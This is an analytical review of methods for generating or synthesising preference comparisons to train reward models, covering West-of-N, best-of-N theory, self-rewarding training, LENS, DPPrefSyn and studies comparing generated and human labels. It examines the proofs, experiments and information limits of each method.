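Pairing a large model's answers with a small model's works well for training a policy directly but badly for training a reward model. When Melikidze and colleagues paired answers from Qwen 3 models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, direct preference optimisation gave the highest average result of any method they tried. A reward model trained on the same pairs gained only 0.10 on RewardBench 2, about a third of the gain from random pairs labelled by a judge. The researchers attribute this to a lack of diversity. The reward model may have learned to recognise which Qwen model wrote an answer, which would fit every training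 label but help little when both answers come from other models. Cui and colleagues had tried to prevent this in UltraFeedback by including models of several sizes from the same series, so that no style always went with high quality.

### The best and worst of many answers

Drawing many answers and keeping the extremes also produces a wide contrast. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) trained a preference model on half of a human-labelled dataset. For each prompt in the other half, they had the policy write 64 new answers, used the preference model to pick the best and worst in a tournament, and paired these two as a new comparison. They then trained the final reward model on an equal mix of human-labelled and generated comparisons. As with synthesis in a model's latent space, the values come from the human-labelled seed comparisons.

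The researchers prove that if the preference model's probabilities are within ε of the true ones for every pair, then with enough answers the new label is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε. An error of at most 5 percentage points would therefore mean at least 90% correct labels. The condition is hard to meet for every pair, because a preference model may be accurate on average and still overrate, say, long lists. If one of the 64 answers is a long list, the tournament will tend to pick it.

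Even perfect selection changes the reward, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show. They suppose that some hidden reward r* ranks all the answers, and that a selector always picks the answer with the highest r* out of N. The mathematics is simplest when the losing answer is a fresh random draw instead of one of the N. The score that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss is then

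$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{P_{\text{best}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where P_base is the chance of drawing the answer once, P_best is its chance of being the best of N, and c(x) is a constant for each prompt. This can be simplified. Let q be the share of draws that an answer beats. It wins if the other N − 1 answers all rank below it, which has probability q^(N−1). If no single answer is very common, the formula therefore becomes

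$$r(x,y) \approx (N-1)\,\log q + \text{constant}$$

The score rises with q, so it ranks answers in the same order as r* does. But it depends only on an answer's percentile, not on the size of r*. Two answers can be far apart in percentile when people barely distinguish them, or close together when people care a great deal about the difference. The table gives the predicted chance that the higher-ranked answer is preferred for two pairs of answers.

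| N | 90th against 50th percentile | 51st against 50th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 50.5% |
| 4 | 85% | 51.5% |
| 16 | 99.99% | 57% |
| 64 | Almost 100% | 78% |

Suppose the answer at the 50th percentile is dangerous and the one at the 51st is safe. With N at 4, the reward model would give them nearly equal scores, even if everyone strongly preferred the safe one. To widen the gap, a developer has to generate more answers that rank between them. Pukdee and colleagues recommend doing this for safety by including many answers that are flawed but not obviously dangerous. A developer can therefore change how much safety affects the reward model's scores without changing any labels.

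In practice, both answers usually come from the same N draws, as in West-of-N. The higher-ranked answer then wins every time, so a wider score gap always lowers the loss. How wide the gaps become depends on the reward model's limits and, presumably, on how long training lasts. If the model's scores are bounded, then as N grows, the gaps it learns approach those it would learn from independent draws, so the ranking is at least approximately right.

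A large N also has a drawback, because it leaves few comparisons between middling answers. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with Skywork-Reward-V2 as the gold reward model. About 2,000 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as about 8,000 pairs at N = 2, but required generating twice as many answers. In a simulation with far more data, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

The proof treats a human annotator, a reward model and a judge each as a selector with some hidden reward. Best-of-N data preserves the selector's ranking, including any mistakes. The proof also assumes that the selector always makes the same choice between the same two answers, so it doesn't cover cases where 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer the other.

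### Models that judge their own answers

In self-rewarding training, the model being trained also scores its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written exchanges and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. To make the scoring examples, they had a model evaluate answers that people had already ranked, and kept its reasoning and scores only when the scores matched the human ranking.

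The fine-tuned model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times against a five-point rubric. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest, trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, and repeated the process with the improved model. People supplied the rubric, the exchanges and the rankings at the start, but added no new labels in the later rounds.

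As the model's answers improved, its rankings also agreed more closely with held-out human rankings, although Yuan and colleagues expect the gains to level off. They found no improvement in mathematics or logical reasoning, and concluded that the training mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* takes the idea to its limit. In the theory that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses, the reward for an answer is simply the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it, with no rubric at all. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal policy gives

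$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With β at 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. A 60–40 split between two answers becomes 69–31 after one round, 84–16 after two and 96–4 after three. This sharpening can work well in reasoning tasks, where the most probable answer is often correct, and the paper cites experiments in which such rewards outperformed trained reward models. But if the 60–40 split reflects a disagreement among people, three rounds will nearly eliminate the minority's answer without anyone being consulted.

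### Can a generated label add information about people?

There is a simple argument that none of these methods can teach a reward model anything new about human values. A generated label depends on the prompt, the two answers and the generator, but not on anyone's reaction to the answers. Generated labels, however many there are, therefore cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the generator already had.

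Information theory has a precise version of this, the data-processing inequality. Let H stand for people's preferences, G for the generator and D for the comparisons it produces. If the prompts and answers reveal nothing further about H, then

$$I(H;D) \le I(H;G)$$

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality is a theorem, so any disagreement has to be about whether its assumptions hold and what follows from it.

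No person reacts to the answers when a model generates a single label, but human reactions usually enter elsewhere in the pipeline. Lee and colleagues chose their judge's prompt by its agreement with people, and Yuan and colleagues discarded judgments that contradicted human rankings. Such interventions can add very little information. Picking the best of 16 prompts conveys at most 4 bits. A human label can convey up to 1 bit, though disagreement reduces this. If people split 75–25 on a pair, and either answer is equally likely beforehand to be the favourite, one person's choice conveys about 0.19 bits about which answer most people prefer. At that rate, Anthropic's 135,296 helpfulness labels could contain thousands of times more information than the choice of a prompt.

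Yet 4 bits can change many labels, because they select among behaviours that a model has already learned. The phrase "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would convey very little without prior knowledge of such people, but a language model has been trained on many descriptions of them. Bai and colleagues conclude that when so few bits guide a system, those bits deserve careful study.

The assumption about prompts and answers is also a simplification, because prompts from real users show what people ask for, and answers from a model trained on human feedback partly reflect that feedback. This doesn't weaken the argument much, since neither shows which of two new answers a person would choose.

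A more serious gap is that a reward model learns from more than its comparisons. It starts from a base model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so the limit depends on the combined information in the generator and the base model. The base model's influence may not be an improvement. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models and found that the values they favoured varied with the base model. Two reward models that differ in this way cannot both match the values of the same group of people.

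Generated labels can be useful even when they add no new information. In the West-of-N experiments, generated comparisons raised accuracy on held-out human labels by up to about 2.3 percentage points, although the preference model that chose them had learned only from human labels the researchers already had. Doubling the human data typically adds about 1 point. Pace and colleagues think the generated comparisons probably helped because they used the policy's own answers, while the human comparisons used answers unlike the policy's. The generated labels applied existing information to the kind of answers that the reward model would have to score. A reward model can also average out a generator's random errors, though not its systematic ones.

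Defenders of generated preferences can make a stronger reply by accepting the inequality but disputing how restrictive it is. A generator may have learned far more about people than a small human dataset can teach. A crowdworker's click records which of two answers one person picked, whereas pretraining text includes advice columns, complaints, reviews and arguments about manners, in which people explain what they want and why. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that pretrained models, given enough attempts, can match or beat their fine-tuned versions at solving problems, which suggests they already have much of the ability that later training appears to add. That evidence concerns competence at tasks, so it only indirectly supports a claim about values.

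UltraFeedback tests this more directly. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-4's scores alone and another on those scores mixed with three human-labelled datasets, then measured how often each predicted human choices.

| Human-labelled test set | GPT-4 scores only | With human data added | Was its training data in the mix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 66.7% | 71.0% | Yes |
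| OpenAI summaries | 66.8% | 74.0% | Yes |
| Stanford SHP | 68.4% | 73.7% | Yes |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 65.1% | 65.2% | No |

Adding human labels improved performance by 4 to 7 points on the datasets they came from but made almost no difference on the one that neither model had trained on. This suggests that GPT-4's scores already contained most of the information about people in general that the human labels could provide. The improvement was specific to each dataset and could reflect its annotators' values, the instructions they received or quirks of the task. But a single unfamiliar test set is weak evidence, and all of these models date from 2023.

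The reply also assumes that what a generator has learned about people's preferences affects its labels. A language model might be able to describe how a devout reader and a secular reader would each react to an answer about grief, but when it acts as a judge, it has to produce one label. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared about 150,000 model responses with data from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study, and found that advanced models do not reflect the diversity of human values. A model may have learned a minority's preferences even if those preferences never affect the labels it gives by default.

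A generator can't have learned how people feel about something that appeared after its training, and it will have learned little about communities that write little online. It also lacks information about what a particular user wants unless that user has provided it.

The inequality therefore shows that a limit exists but not where it lies. Nobody can calculate I(H;G) for a commercial judge, because that would require a full description of people's preferences, and no such description exists. Finding out how much information about those preferences survives requires training one reward model on generated labels and another on elicited labels for the same pairs, then testing both on new choices by the people whose values matter. Overall accuracy won't be enough, because two judges that agree with people equally often can make very different errors, and one judge's errors may all fall on a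 single group or kind of question.

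## What does synthesis in a model's latent space preserve?

LENS, the method Tao and colleagues use to multiply human-labelled seed comparisons, doesn't have a model write new text or compare answers, so a judge model's preferences can't influence this step. Anything the copied comparisons contain about human values comes from the seed comparisons and the language model that represents them.

### How LENS makes a comparison

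The language model (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in most of the experiments) processes a prompt together with an answer, and LENS takes the 4,096 numbers in the model's final layer as the embedding. Each seed comparison gives two embeddings, e⁺ for the preferred answer and e⁻ for the rejected one.

LENS then trains a variational autoencoder, a pair of small networks, on these embeddings. The encoder compresses each embedding into a code of 16 numbers, with a range of likely values for each number, so an answer corresponds to a small cloud of codes. The decoder turns any code back into 4,096 numbers. Training penalises differences between the original and decoded embeddings, as well as clouds that differ greatly from a standard bell curve, so that codes near a real answer's code decode to something plausible. A further term rewards distance between the clouds of the preferred and rejected answers.

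LENS makes copies by adding random noise with a variance of 0.01 to each number in a code, keeping the noisy codes to which the autoencoder assigns the highest probability, and decoding them. It pairs preferred embeddings, original or synthetic, with rejected ones. It then trains a two-layer scoring network on all the pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss, while the language model's weights stay fixed.

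The paper's pairing formula isn't limited to answers to the same prompt. Taken literally, it could pair a refusal to help with a burglary, preferred for one prompt, with a decent soup recipe, rejected for another, and label the refusal as better. Nobody made that judgment, and the original comparisons don't support it.

The separation between preferred and rejected answers matters a great deal in LENS. The encoder's last layer has a separate version for each kind of answer. At fourfold augmentation, LENS scored 1.96 on the paper's main measure of quality, compared with 1.43 for the seeds alone. When Tao and colleagues made the two kinds of answer share every layer, the score fell to 1.47, which removed nearly all of the gain. Too much separation also hurt, and they suspect it made the synthetic pairs too easy to tell apart. LENS therefore does more than add random noise to each answer. It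 may also strengthen whatever distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones in the seeds, whether that was clarity or length.

### When the order survives

Tao and colleagues prove a lower limit on how far the copies of a preferred answer stay ahead of the copies of the rejected answer it was paired with. The limit refers to r*, the scoring network that would have the lowest expected loss on comparisons from the same source, among all networks of the chosen kind. If ê⁺ and ê⁻ are the synthetic embeddings, then with high probability

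$$r^*(\hat e^+) - r^*(\hat e^-) \;\ge\; r^*(e^+) - r^*(e^-) - 2L_r\,(L_g\,t + \varepsilon)^{\alpha}$$

Here t is how far the noise moves the 16-number code, and L_g is the most the decoder can magnify that movement. The reconstruction error ε is how far encoding and decoding shift an embedding even without noise. L_r and α limit how quickly r* can change as an embedding moves, and when α is 1, L_r is the steepest slope of r*. The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which both answers move and the preferred answer's score falls while the rejected answer's score rises.

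For 16 numbers with a noise variance of 0.01, the paper's formula gives t ≈ 0.64 at 95% probability. The other values here are invented. If both slopes and α are 1 and ε is 0.2, the margin can shrink by at most 2 × (0.64 + 0.2) = 1.68. If r* puts the preferred seed answer 2.5 points ahead, its copy stays at least 0.82 ahead and the order survives. If the original margin is 1 point, the lower bound is −0.68, so the order may flip. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 1.68 means that 84% of people agree. With these numbers, the theorem guarantees the order only for preferences more widely shared than that, which excludes a 60–40 split.

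The paper gives no values for the two slopes, so readers can't tell whether real pairs meet the condition. The theorem also requires a limit on every embedding's reconstruction error, but the researchers measured an average, about 0.83 with 1,000 seeds. If both slopes were 1, an error of that size could shrink the margin by up to about 3 points, slightly more than the average seed margin of 2.86.

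A direct check was more encouraging. Tao and colleagues trained a scoring network on 100,000 human-labelled comparisons as a stand-in for r*. By this network's scores, the average margin fell only from 2.86 for the original pairs to 2.64 for the synthetic ones, and 93.9% of the pairs kept their order, while about one in sixteen were reversed.

This shows that the copies preserve the order that r* gives, which is not necessarily the order people would give. Although r* is the best network of its kind, it can't respond to anything the embedding leaves out, and it is best at predicting the labels in the dataset, including annotators' systematic mistakes. If r* reproduces the crowdworkers' preference for broken web links, the theorem guarantees that the copies preserve that preference too whenever the margin is wide enough.

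### When more copies should help

A second theorem concerns how much the scoring network learns. Its estimation error is the difference between its expected loss and that of r*. Tao and colleagues start with N seed comparisons and use synthetic ones to expand the set to kN. More pairs should reduce sampling error, but imperfect copies introduce a bias that further copying can't remove. Their proof divides an upper limit on the error with augmentation by an upper limit on the error without it, which gives

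$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,N^{1/2-p}$$

where ρ sets the size of the bias relative to the sampling error, and p describes how quickly the reconstruction error falls as seeds accumulate. Augmentation improves the limit when this ratio is below 1. As k grows, the ratio approaches ρN^(1/2−p).

The researchers conclude that augmentation helps once N exceeds a threshold, which they estimate at 66 seeds. But the proof reverses an inequality. They estimate p ≈ 0.26, and the constants they report give ρ ≈ 0.37. Since p is below one half, the ratio rises with N, so 66 is a maximum. With 1,000 seeds the ratio tends towards 1.9, and no amount of augmentation improves the limit. Sampling error falls faster than reconstruction error as seeds accumulate, so adding imperfect copies becomes less worthwhile. The threshold would be a minimum only if p were greater than one half.

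The proof also treats all kN pairs as independent, although they derive from the same N seeds. It compares upper bounds on the two errors, but a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error. The theorem therefore neither explains why LENS might work with 1,000 seeds nor shows that it fails, so experiments are needed to find out whether it works.

### What the experiments measured

Tao and colleagues drew 1,000 seed comparisons from each of two human-labelled datasets, HH-RLHF (Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). They trained reward models in several ways and used each one to pick the best of 16 answers to new prompts. A gold reward model then scored the chosen answers. The table gives the average scores before and after augmentation expanded the data eightfold.

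| Method | HH-RLHF, seeds only | HH-RLHF, 8× | TL;DR, seeds only | TL;DR, 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 1.43 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.48 |
| New text, all weights trained | 1.49 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 1.23 |
| New text, small scoring network | 1.43 | 1.73 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Noise added directly to embeddings | 1.43 | 1.46 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Sampling from a bell curve over embeddings | 1.43 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

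LENS also beat the text methods at twofold and fourfold augmentation, and with five other base models. It also takes little compute. The autoencoder has half a million parameters, and generating the data took 0.2 hours, compared with 3.6 hours for writing and scoring new answers with an 8-billion-parameter model.

LENS outperformed the text methods in the table even though their labels came from a reward model trained on the full datasets, each with over 100,000 comparisons. Their pairs could therefore contain far more information about people's choices than the 1,000 seeds available to LENS. LENS's gain probably comes from discouraging the scoring network from memorising the seeds, since the network has to give similar scores to the embeddings around each one. The paper does not compare LENS with more ordinary ways of preventing memorisation, such as penalising large weights, so it is unclear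 how much the autoencoder itself contributes.

Adding noise directly to all 4,096 numbers, however, barely helped. Sampling embeddings from a bell curve, without the autoencoder, made the reward model worse each time the researchers added more data, presumably because many of the vectors resembled no real answer. The amount of noise also mattered. At fourfold augmentation on HH-RLHF, a variance of 0.001 gave a score of 1.63, 0.01 gave 1.96, and 1.0 gave 1.51. A variance of 1.0 equals that of the bell curve the codes are trained to match, so it can move a copy far from its original.

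The scores are easier to interpret as probabilities. If the gold model's scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, an advantage of 0.27 over the best text method means that the gold model would prefer the typical answer LENS picked to that method's about 57% of the time. But the gold model's preferences can be debatable. In one example, a teenager asks on Reddit how to invite a girl to a movie after an awkward earlier attempt. The gold model gave 3.4 to a summary about whether it's worth risking rejection, and −0.3 to one that mentions the awkward encounter. That gap implies that the first summary would be preferred about 98% of the time, yet plenty of readers might want the encounter in the summary.

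The paper's other main test also had no human judges. Tao and colleagues used two reward models, one trained with LENS and one with generated text, each to choose answers for fine-tuning a policy. GPT-4 picked the LENS policy's answer 61% of the time.

The paper does use human labels for one purpose, which is to estimate the constants in its second theorem. It measures the loss of augmented and unaugmented scoring networks on 10,000 test comparisons from HH-RLHF. The paper doesn't list these losses, but they can be roughly reconstructed from the fitted constants. With 1,000 seeds, the loss exceeds that of r* by about 0.49 without augmentation and 0.81 when synthetic pairs double the dataset. Augmentation therefore seems to have made the predicted probabilities of human choices less accurate. This doesn't contradict the gold scores outright, because a scoring network can rank answers better,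 which is all that best-of-N needs, and still exaggerate the gaps between them. But the paper's only evidence from held-out human judgments points in the opposite direction from its headline result. Reporting how often each network ranked those test pairs correctly would have helped show whether augmentation improved the rankings.

### What taught the gold reward model?

The gold model comes from *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which released two reward models trained on the same 81,973 comparisons, few of them labeled by people.

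| Dataset | Comparisons | Share | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | 73% | ArmoRM, another reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | Human ratings of helpfulness |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | A rule applied largely to GPT-4's labels |

The Skywork researchers list WildGuardMix as human-labelled, but that is true mainly of its test set. *WildGuard* (2024) reports that GPT-4 labelled the answers in the training set, which other models had written, and that people checked a sample of 500 items. They agreed with GPT-4 about whether the answer was a refusal on 95% of items, but about whether it was harmful on only 82%. The Skywork team then applied a rule, marking refusals as preferred when the request was harmful and helpful answers as preferred when it was harmless. Only the HelpSteer2 labels, 9% of the total, clearly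 rest on people's judgments of the answers.

Another problem with the labels was that ArmoRM often scored answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters above those from models with 70 billion, which the researchers took to be a bias. When choosing which pairs to keep, they therefore subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores and 0.05 from those of one of the larger models. Half of the Magpie comparisons they kept were about mathematics and another 14% about coding, whereas advice made up less than 8%. This is an odd mix of training data for a model that stands in for human judgment of harmlessness and Reddit summaries.

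*Skywork-Reward-V2* trained a separate reward model on each of many public datasets. The model trained on Magpie Ultra averaged 55.5 over seven benchmarks, and the one trained on HelpSteer2 averaged 63.6. A third of the gold model's comparisons came from Magpie Ultra, but only from a highly rated selection, which may be better than the whole dataset.

The gold model was not trained on HH-RLHF, TL;DR or the synthetic embeddings, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to favour LENS. Its scores are reasonable evidence that LENS finds answers that a good general-purpose reward model rates highly. They are much weaker evidence that people prefer those answers, because a preference shared among models would raise the scores even if people liked the answers no more than before.

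### Private synthesis with readable pairs

Another reason to synthesise comparisons is that real ones can expose what people asked a chatbot and what they believe. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, describe DPPrefSyn, which learns from private comparisons and produces new ones that a developer can share. It relies on differential privacy, a limit on how much one record can affect the output. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one comparison, and any set S of possible outputs, the procedure A must satisfy

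$$P[A(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

This ε is a privacy budget, unrelated to reconstruction error. When ε is 2 and δ is tiny, one comparison can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most about 7.4.

DPPrefSyn embeds both answers in each private comparison and subtracts the rejected embedding from the preferred one. It reduces each difference to 20 numbers, sorts the differences into five clusters and trains a linear scorer on each cluster, adding noise at every stage. A language model then writes five answers to each public prompt. For each prompt, DPPrefSyn picks a cluster at random, with larger clusters more likely, and uses its scorer to select the best and worst answers as a new comparison. DPPrefSyn labels new text with scorers trained on human labels, whereas LENS copies labels.

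Gao and Yang fine-tuned a small model, Pythia-2.8B, on the synthetic data and had GPT-4o compare its answers with the preferred answers in the human datasets. For HH-RLHF at ε = 2, the model trained on synthetic data won 56.5% of the time, compared with 38.7% for the model trained on the real data without privacy protection. By the data-processing inequality, synthesis can't add information about the annotators' preferences that the real comparisons lack, so the improvement must come from something else.

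Most of the advantage seems to come from better answers. Before using any comparisons, the researchers trained Pythia to imitate the preferred answers, and this alone took the synthetic-data model to 55.2%. Training on the comparisons added just over a point. Gao and Yang also ran a control on another dataset, OpenAssistant, in which the private-training baseline used answers from the same generator as DPPrefSyn. The baseline's win rate rose from 6.1% to 9.5%, compared with 11.9% for DPPrefSyn. They reasonably conclude that a stronger generator doesn't explain the whole advantage, but it does explain more than half. Changing the generator had an even larger effect when they trained Qwen-3-4B. The model won 86.5% of comparisons when trained on answers from a Qwen model and 51.7% when trained on answers from a Llama model, although the private preferences were the same.

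Gao and Yang used human choices to test the kind of linear scorer their method uses. It predicted 66% of the HH-RLHF test labels correctly, compared with 62% for a GPT-2 reward model with all its weights trained. This supports using simple scorers, but the test didn't measure how well a reward model trained on the finished synthetic data would predict people's choices.

In one of the synthetic comparisons, the preferred answer is false. The prompt asks why 4/16 equals 1/4, and the preferred answer claims that the numerator, 4, "is equal to 1/4" and that the denominator, 16, equals 4. The rejected answer says only that one can compare numerators and denominators, which is useless but not false.

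### What happens to values, errors and gaps

Copying a label eight times doesn't add the opinions of more people. If 60% of people prefer brief answers to detailed ones, an estimate of that share from 1,000 independent labels would typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points. With 8,000 independent labels, the error would fall to about 0.5 points. Copying each of the 1,000 labels eight times leaves it at 1.5, because the copies repeat the mistakes and odd choices in the original labels. Noise in the embeddings can stop a network from memorising those mistakes, but it can't identify which labels were mistakes. Systematic errors also remain, because all the labels that might have contradicted them come from the same annotators.

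Synthesis is also unlikely to fill gaps in the seed data. A kind of question that makes up one in 1,000 comparisons has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 randomly chosen seeds, and LENS generates examples only near the seeds it has. If the seeds include no religious answers, adding noise to secular ones is unlikely to create any with a meaningful label. The autoencoder may also lose some distinctions that are in the seeds. It compresses 4,096 numbers into 16 and is trained to reconstruct embeddings well on average, so it probably loses features that matter in only a few comparisons first.

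LENS adds the assumption that answers with similar embeddings deserve similar scores. This is sensible for most changes of wording but riskier when a small change matters a lot, as when one answer recommends two tablets and another recommends ten. If the language model gives these answers nearly the same embedding, noise could move a copy of the safe answer closer to the dangerous one while keeping its "preferred" label.

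DPPrefSyn can cover prompts that the annotators never saw, but only by assuming that their preferences carry over to those prompts. It could also remove minority preferences because, to protect privacy, it discards small clusters. With five clusters, the cutoff is a ninth of the comparisons, or about 17,900 for HH-RLHF. Differential privacy limits the influence of one comparison, not of a large group, so a 10% minority could in principle keep its own scorer, but this rule would discard its cluster. The researchers found that clusters can separate different tastes, but they tested this without privacy noise and with annotators simulated by GPT-4, half preferring answers for schoolchildren and half answers for PhD students. Real disagreements are rarely this clear or evenly split.

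Because DPPrefSyn produces text, a developer can show its comparisons to people from the groups whose preferences they should reflect and count how often those people agree with the labels. With LENS, the developer can only test the finished reward model.

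## How well do reward models trained on generated comparisons predict human choices?

Few researchers have trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from a language model, then compared how well the two predict new human choices. Driss and colleagues made the largest recent attempt, using the 155,577 Arena comparisons that Gemini 3 Flash had relabelled. In their experiments, a generated label was much less useful than a human one, but a few thousand human labels made the generated ones far more useful.

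### Relabelled votes from Arena

Gemini was prompted to judge from the user's perspective and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, detail and, where it applied, creativity. It picked the same answer as the Arena user on 68.1% of pairs. Only one person voted on each pair, so some mismatches may reflect disagreement among people rather than mistakes by Gemini.

Driss and colleagues then trained two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, as reward models, one on 45,000 of the human labels and the other on 110,000 of Gemini's. The Gemini sample was larger because generated labels are cheaper. They drew both samples at random from the same pool, but the two contained different pairs.

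The test set was 547 comparisons from Arena's "Expert" collection, which contains users' votes on sophisticated, specialised prompts. The researchers measured the Bradley–Terry loss on these votes, the same quantity that training minimises. Lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69.

Training on the 45,000 human labels produced a lower loss than training on the 110,000 generated ones. Training on both sets was better than training on the generated labels alone, but no better than training on the human labels alone.

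One possible reason is that Gemini's labels contain less information about people's votes. Suppose, as a simplification, that each generated label is a human vote that someone has swapped at random with probability 0.319. When opinion is close to evenly split, such a label carries only this fraction of the information in a real vote:

$$(1 - 2 \times 0.319)^2 \approx 0.13$$

At that rate, 110,000 generated labels are about as useful as 14,000 human labels. A reward model trained on them would predict human choices less accurately than one trained on 45,000 human labels, even if Gemini had no systematic biases.

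Overconfidence could have the same effect on the loss. Suppose that 68% of people prefer one answer in every pair and that Gemini always picks that answer. A reward model trained on Gemini's labels might learn to give the popular answer a 90% chance. It would rank every pair correctly, but its loss on human votes would be 0.81, worse than always predicting 50%. A model that predicted 68% would have a loss of 0.63.

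The paper compares the two sets of labels by loss, not accuracy, so the gap could come from ranking answers in the wrong order or from overconfidence. The difference matters for best-of-N selection, because overconfidence doesn't change which answer scores highest. A developer could test for overconfidence by dividing all the scores by a constant fitted to some human labels and measuring the loss again. If the gap disappeared, the model had learned the right order from the generated labels, but with the wrong margins.

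The test also favors the human labels, because the votes used for training and testing come from users of the same website, and a reward model can learn habits particular to those users. At 0.5 billion parameters, the reward model is also very small, so a larger one might make better use of Gemini's labels.

### Using human labels to weight generated ones

The researchers got much better results by letting some comparisons count for more than others. Their method gives each training comparison i a weight w_i, which multiplies its loss. All the weights start at 1. After training the reward model for a while, the method measures its loss on a separate target set of human-labelled comparisons, 3,000 of them for Expert. It then calculates how that loss would have changed if each training comparison had counted slightly more, and adjusts the weights accordingly:

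$$w_i \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; w_i - \eta\, \frac{\partial L_{\text{target}}}{\partial w_i}\right)$$

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. Comparisons that raise the target loss lose weight, possibly to zero, and those that lower it gain weight. The derivative is hard to calculate because it has to follow the effect of each comparison through many steps of training. In most of the experiments, the researchers divided a training run into ten segments, updated the comparison weights after each one, and repeated the run several times.

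The procedure gradually lowered the weights of 10,000 added comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, although nothing in the procedure identified them as suspect.

With weighting, Gemini's labels alone came much closer to the human labels, and a mixture of human and generated labels achieved the lowest loss, so many of the generated labels must have been useful. But the method cannot correct wrong labels. It also uses 3,000 human choices to identify which labels help, so "generated labels alone" is a slightly misleading description of the weighted result.

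The target set can also be too small. When the researchers weighted all 155,577 human comparisons to suit Expert, the loss on the test set fell for the first few updates, then rose while the loss on the target set kept falling, because the weights had begun to overfit the 3,000 votes in the target set.

A separate experiment used a test set for science, mathematics and coding, whose labels came from other sources. For some pairs, annotators with a relevant degree or software experience had compared the answers. For others, the label marked a correct piece of mathematics as better than an incorrect one, so it recorded correctness rather than preference. A reward model trained on all the Arena votes had a loss of 0.663 on this set, equivalent to giving the answer labelled better a 52% chance every time. Weighting the same votes reduced the loss to 0.557, equivalent to 57%. The Arena votes were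 almost useless for predicting these labels until the researchers weighted them, so reward models trained on elicited preferences can also predict poorly when the people or the task change.

### What the same money buys

The same budget buys far more generated labels than human ones, so comparing 110,000 generated labels with 45,000 human ones understates the advantage of generated labels in quantity. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of data at equal cost. They estimate that a generated comparison costs about $0.01 for general helpfulness and $0.02 for summaries, while a human one costs $1.30. At these prices, $1,000 buys 98,000 generated comparisons about helpfulness or 769 human ones.

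Neither price is fixed. The figure for human comparisons comes from what Anthropic paid crowdworkers for a project in 2022. Nearly all of the cost of generated comparisons comes from running the judge, Qwen3-32B, which compared each pair 32 times in random order and took the majority vote. A single vote per pair would have cut the cost to about a twentieth of a cent.

The researchers trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to imitate the preferred answers in a dataset, then used direct preference optimisation to train them on the comparisons. To evaluate the results, they had another language model, gpt-oss-20b, compare each trained model's answers to 2,048 prompts with answers that people had preferred in existing datasets.

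Most of the benefit from generated data came from the first few hundred dollars spent, after which win rates levelled off or fell. Olmo 3's helpfulness win rate dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 level, while the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the generator, a single model with 8 billion parameters, and the single judge could add little new information. A stronger generator might allow higher win rates.

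Training on $1,000 worth of human comparisons from HelpSteer3 made little difference. Training on $13,000 worth, or 10,000 comparisons, beat the best generated result on helpfulness for two of the three base models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On summaries, human comparisons never matched the best generated result, and a small amount of them made Qwen 2.5 worse. It won 41% of its summary comparisons before training, 20% after training on $300 worth of human data, and 53% after training on $15,600 worth.

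Splitting $13,000 between human and generated data didn't help either. With 95% to 99% of the money spent on human data, Llama's win rate on summaries was 52% to 56%, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for the best generated dataset. Unlike Driss and colleagues, Banerjee and colleagues gave every comparison the same weight.

The datasets grouped as "human data" also differed widely. Training on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) made all three base models worse than they had been without it. SHP labels a Reddit comment as preferred if it outscored another posted earlier. Nobody was asked to compare the two, and scores also reflect visibility and humour. Models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data did worse than those trained on HelpSteer3, even though the test prompts came from Anthropic's own dataset.

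The study offers only indirect evidence about reward models, because it didn't train any. Its results depend on how the policy writes as well as on how well the labels predict people's choices.

The summaries in the datasets also differed. Those in the human data came from a project published in 2020, while a newer model wrote the generated ones. A policy that perfectly imitated the preferred summaries in the human data would win only about half of its comparisons against other summaries of the same kind. The gap between 59% and 72% could therefore be due more to better summaries than to better labels. Gao and Yang's experiments with private data had the same complication.

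The researchers checked gpt-oss-20b's verdicts against two people, both authors of the paper, on 50 comparisons for each task.

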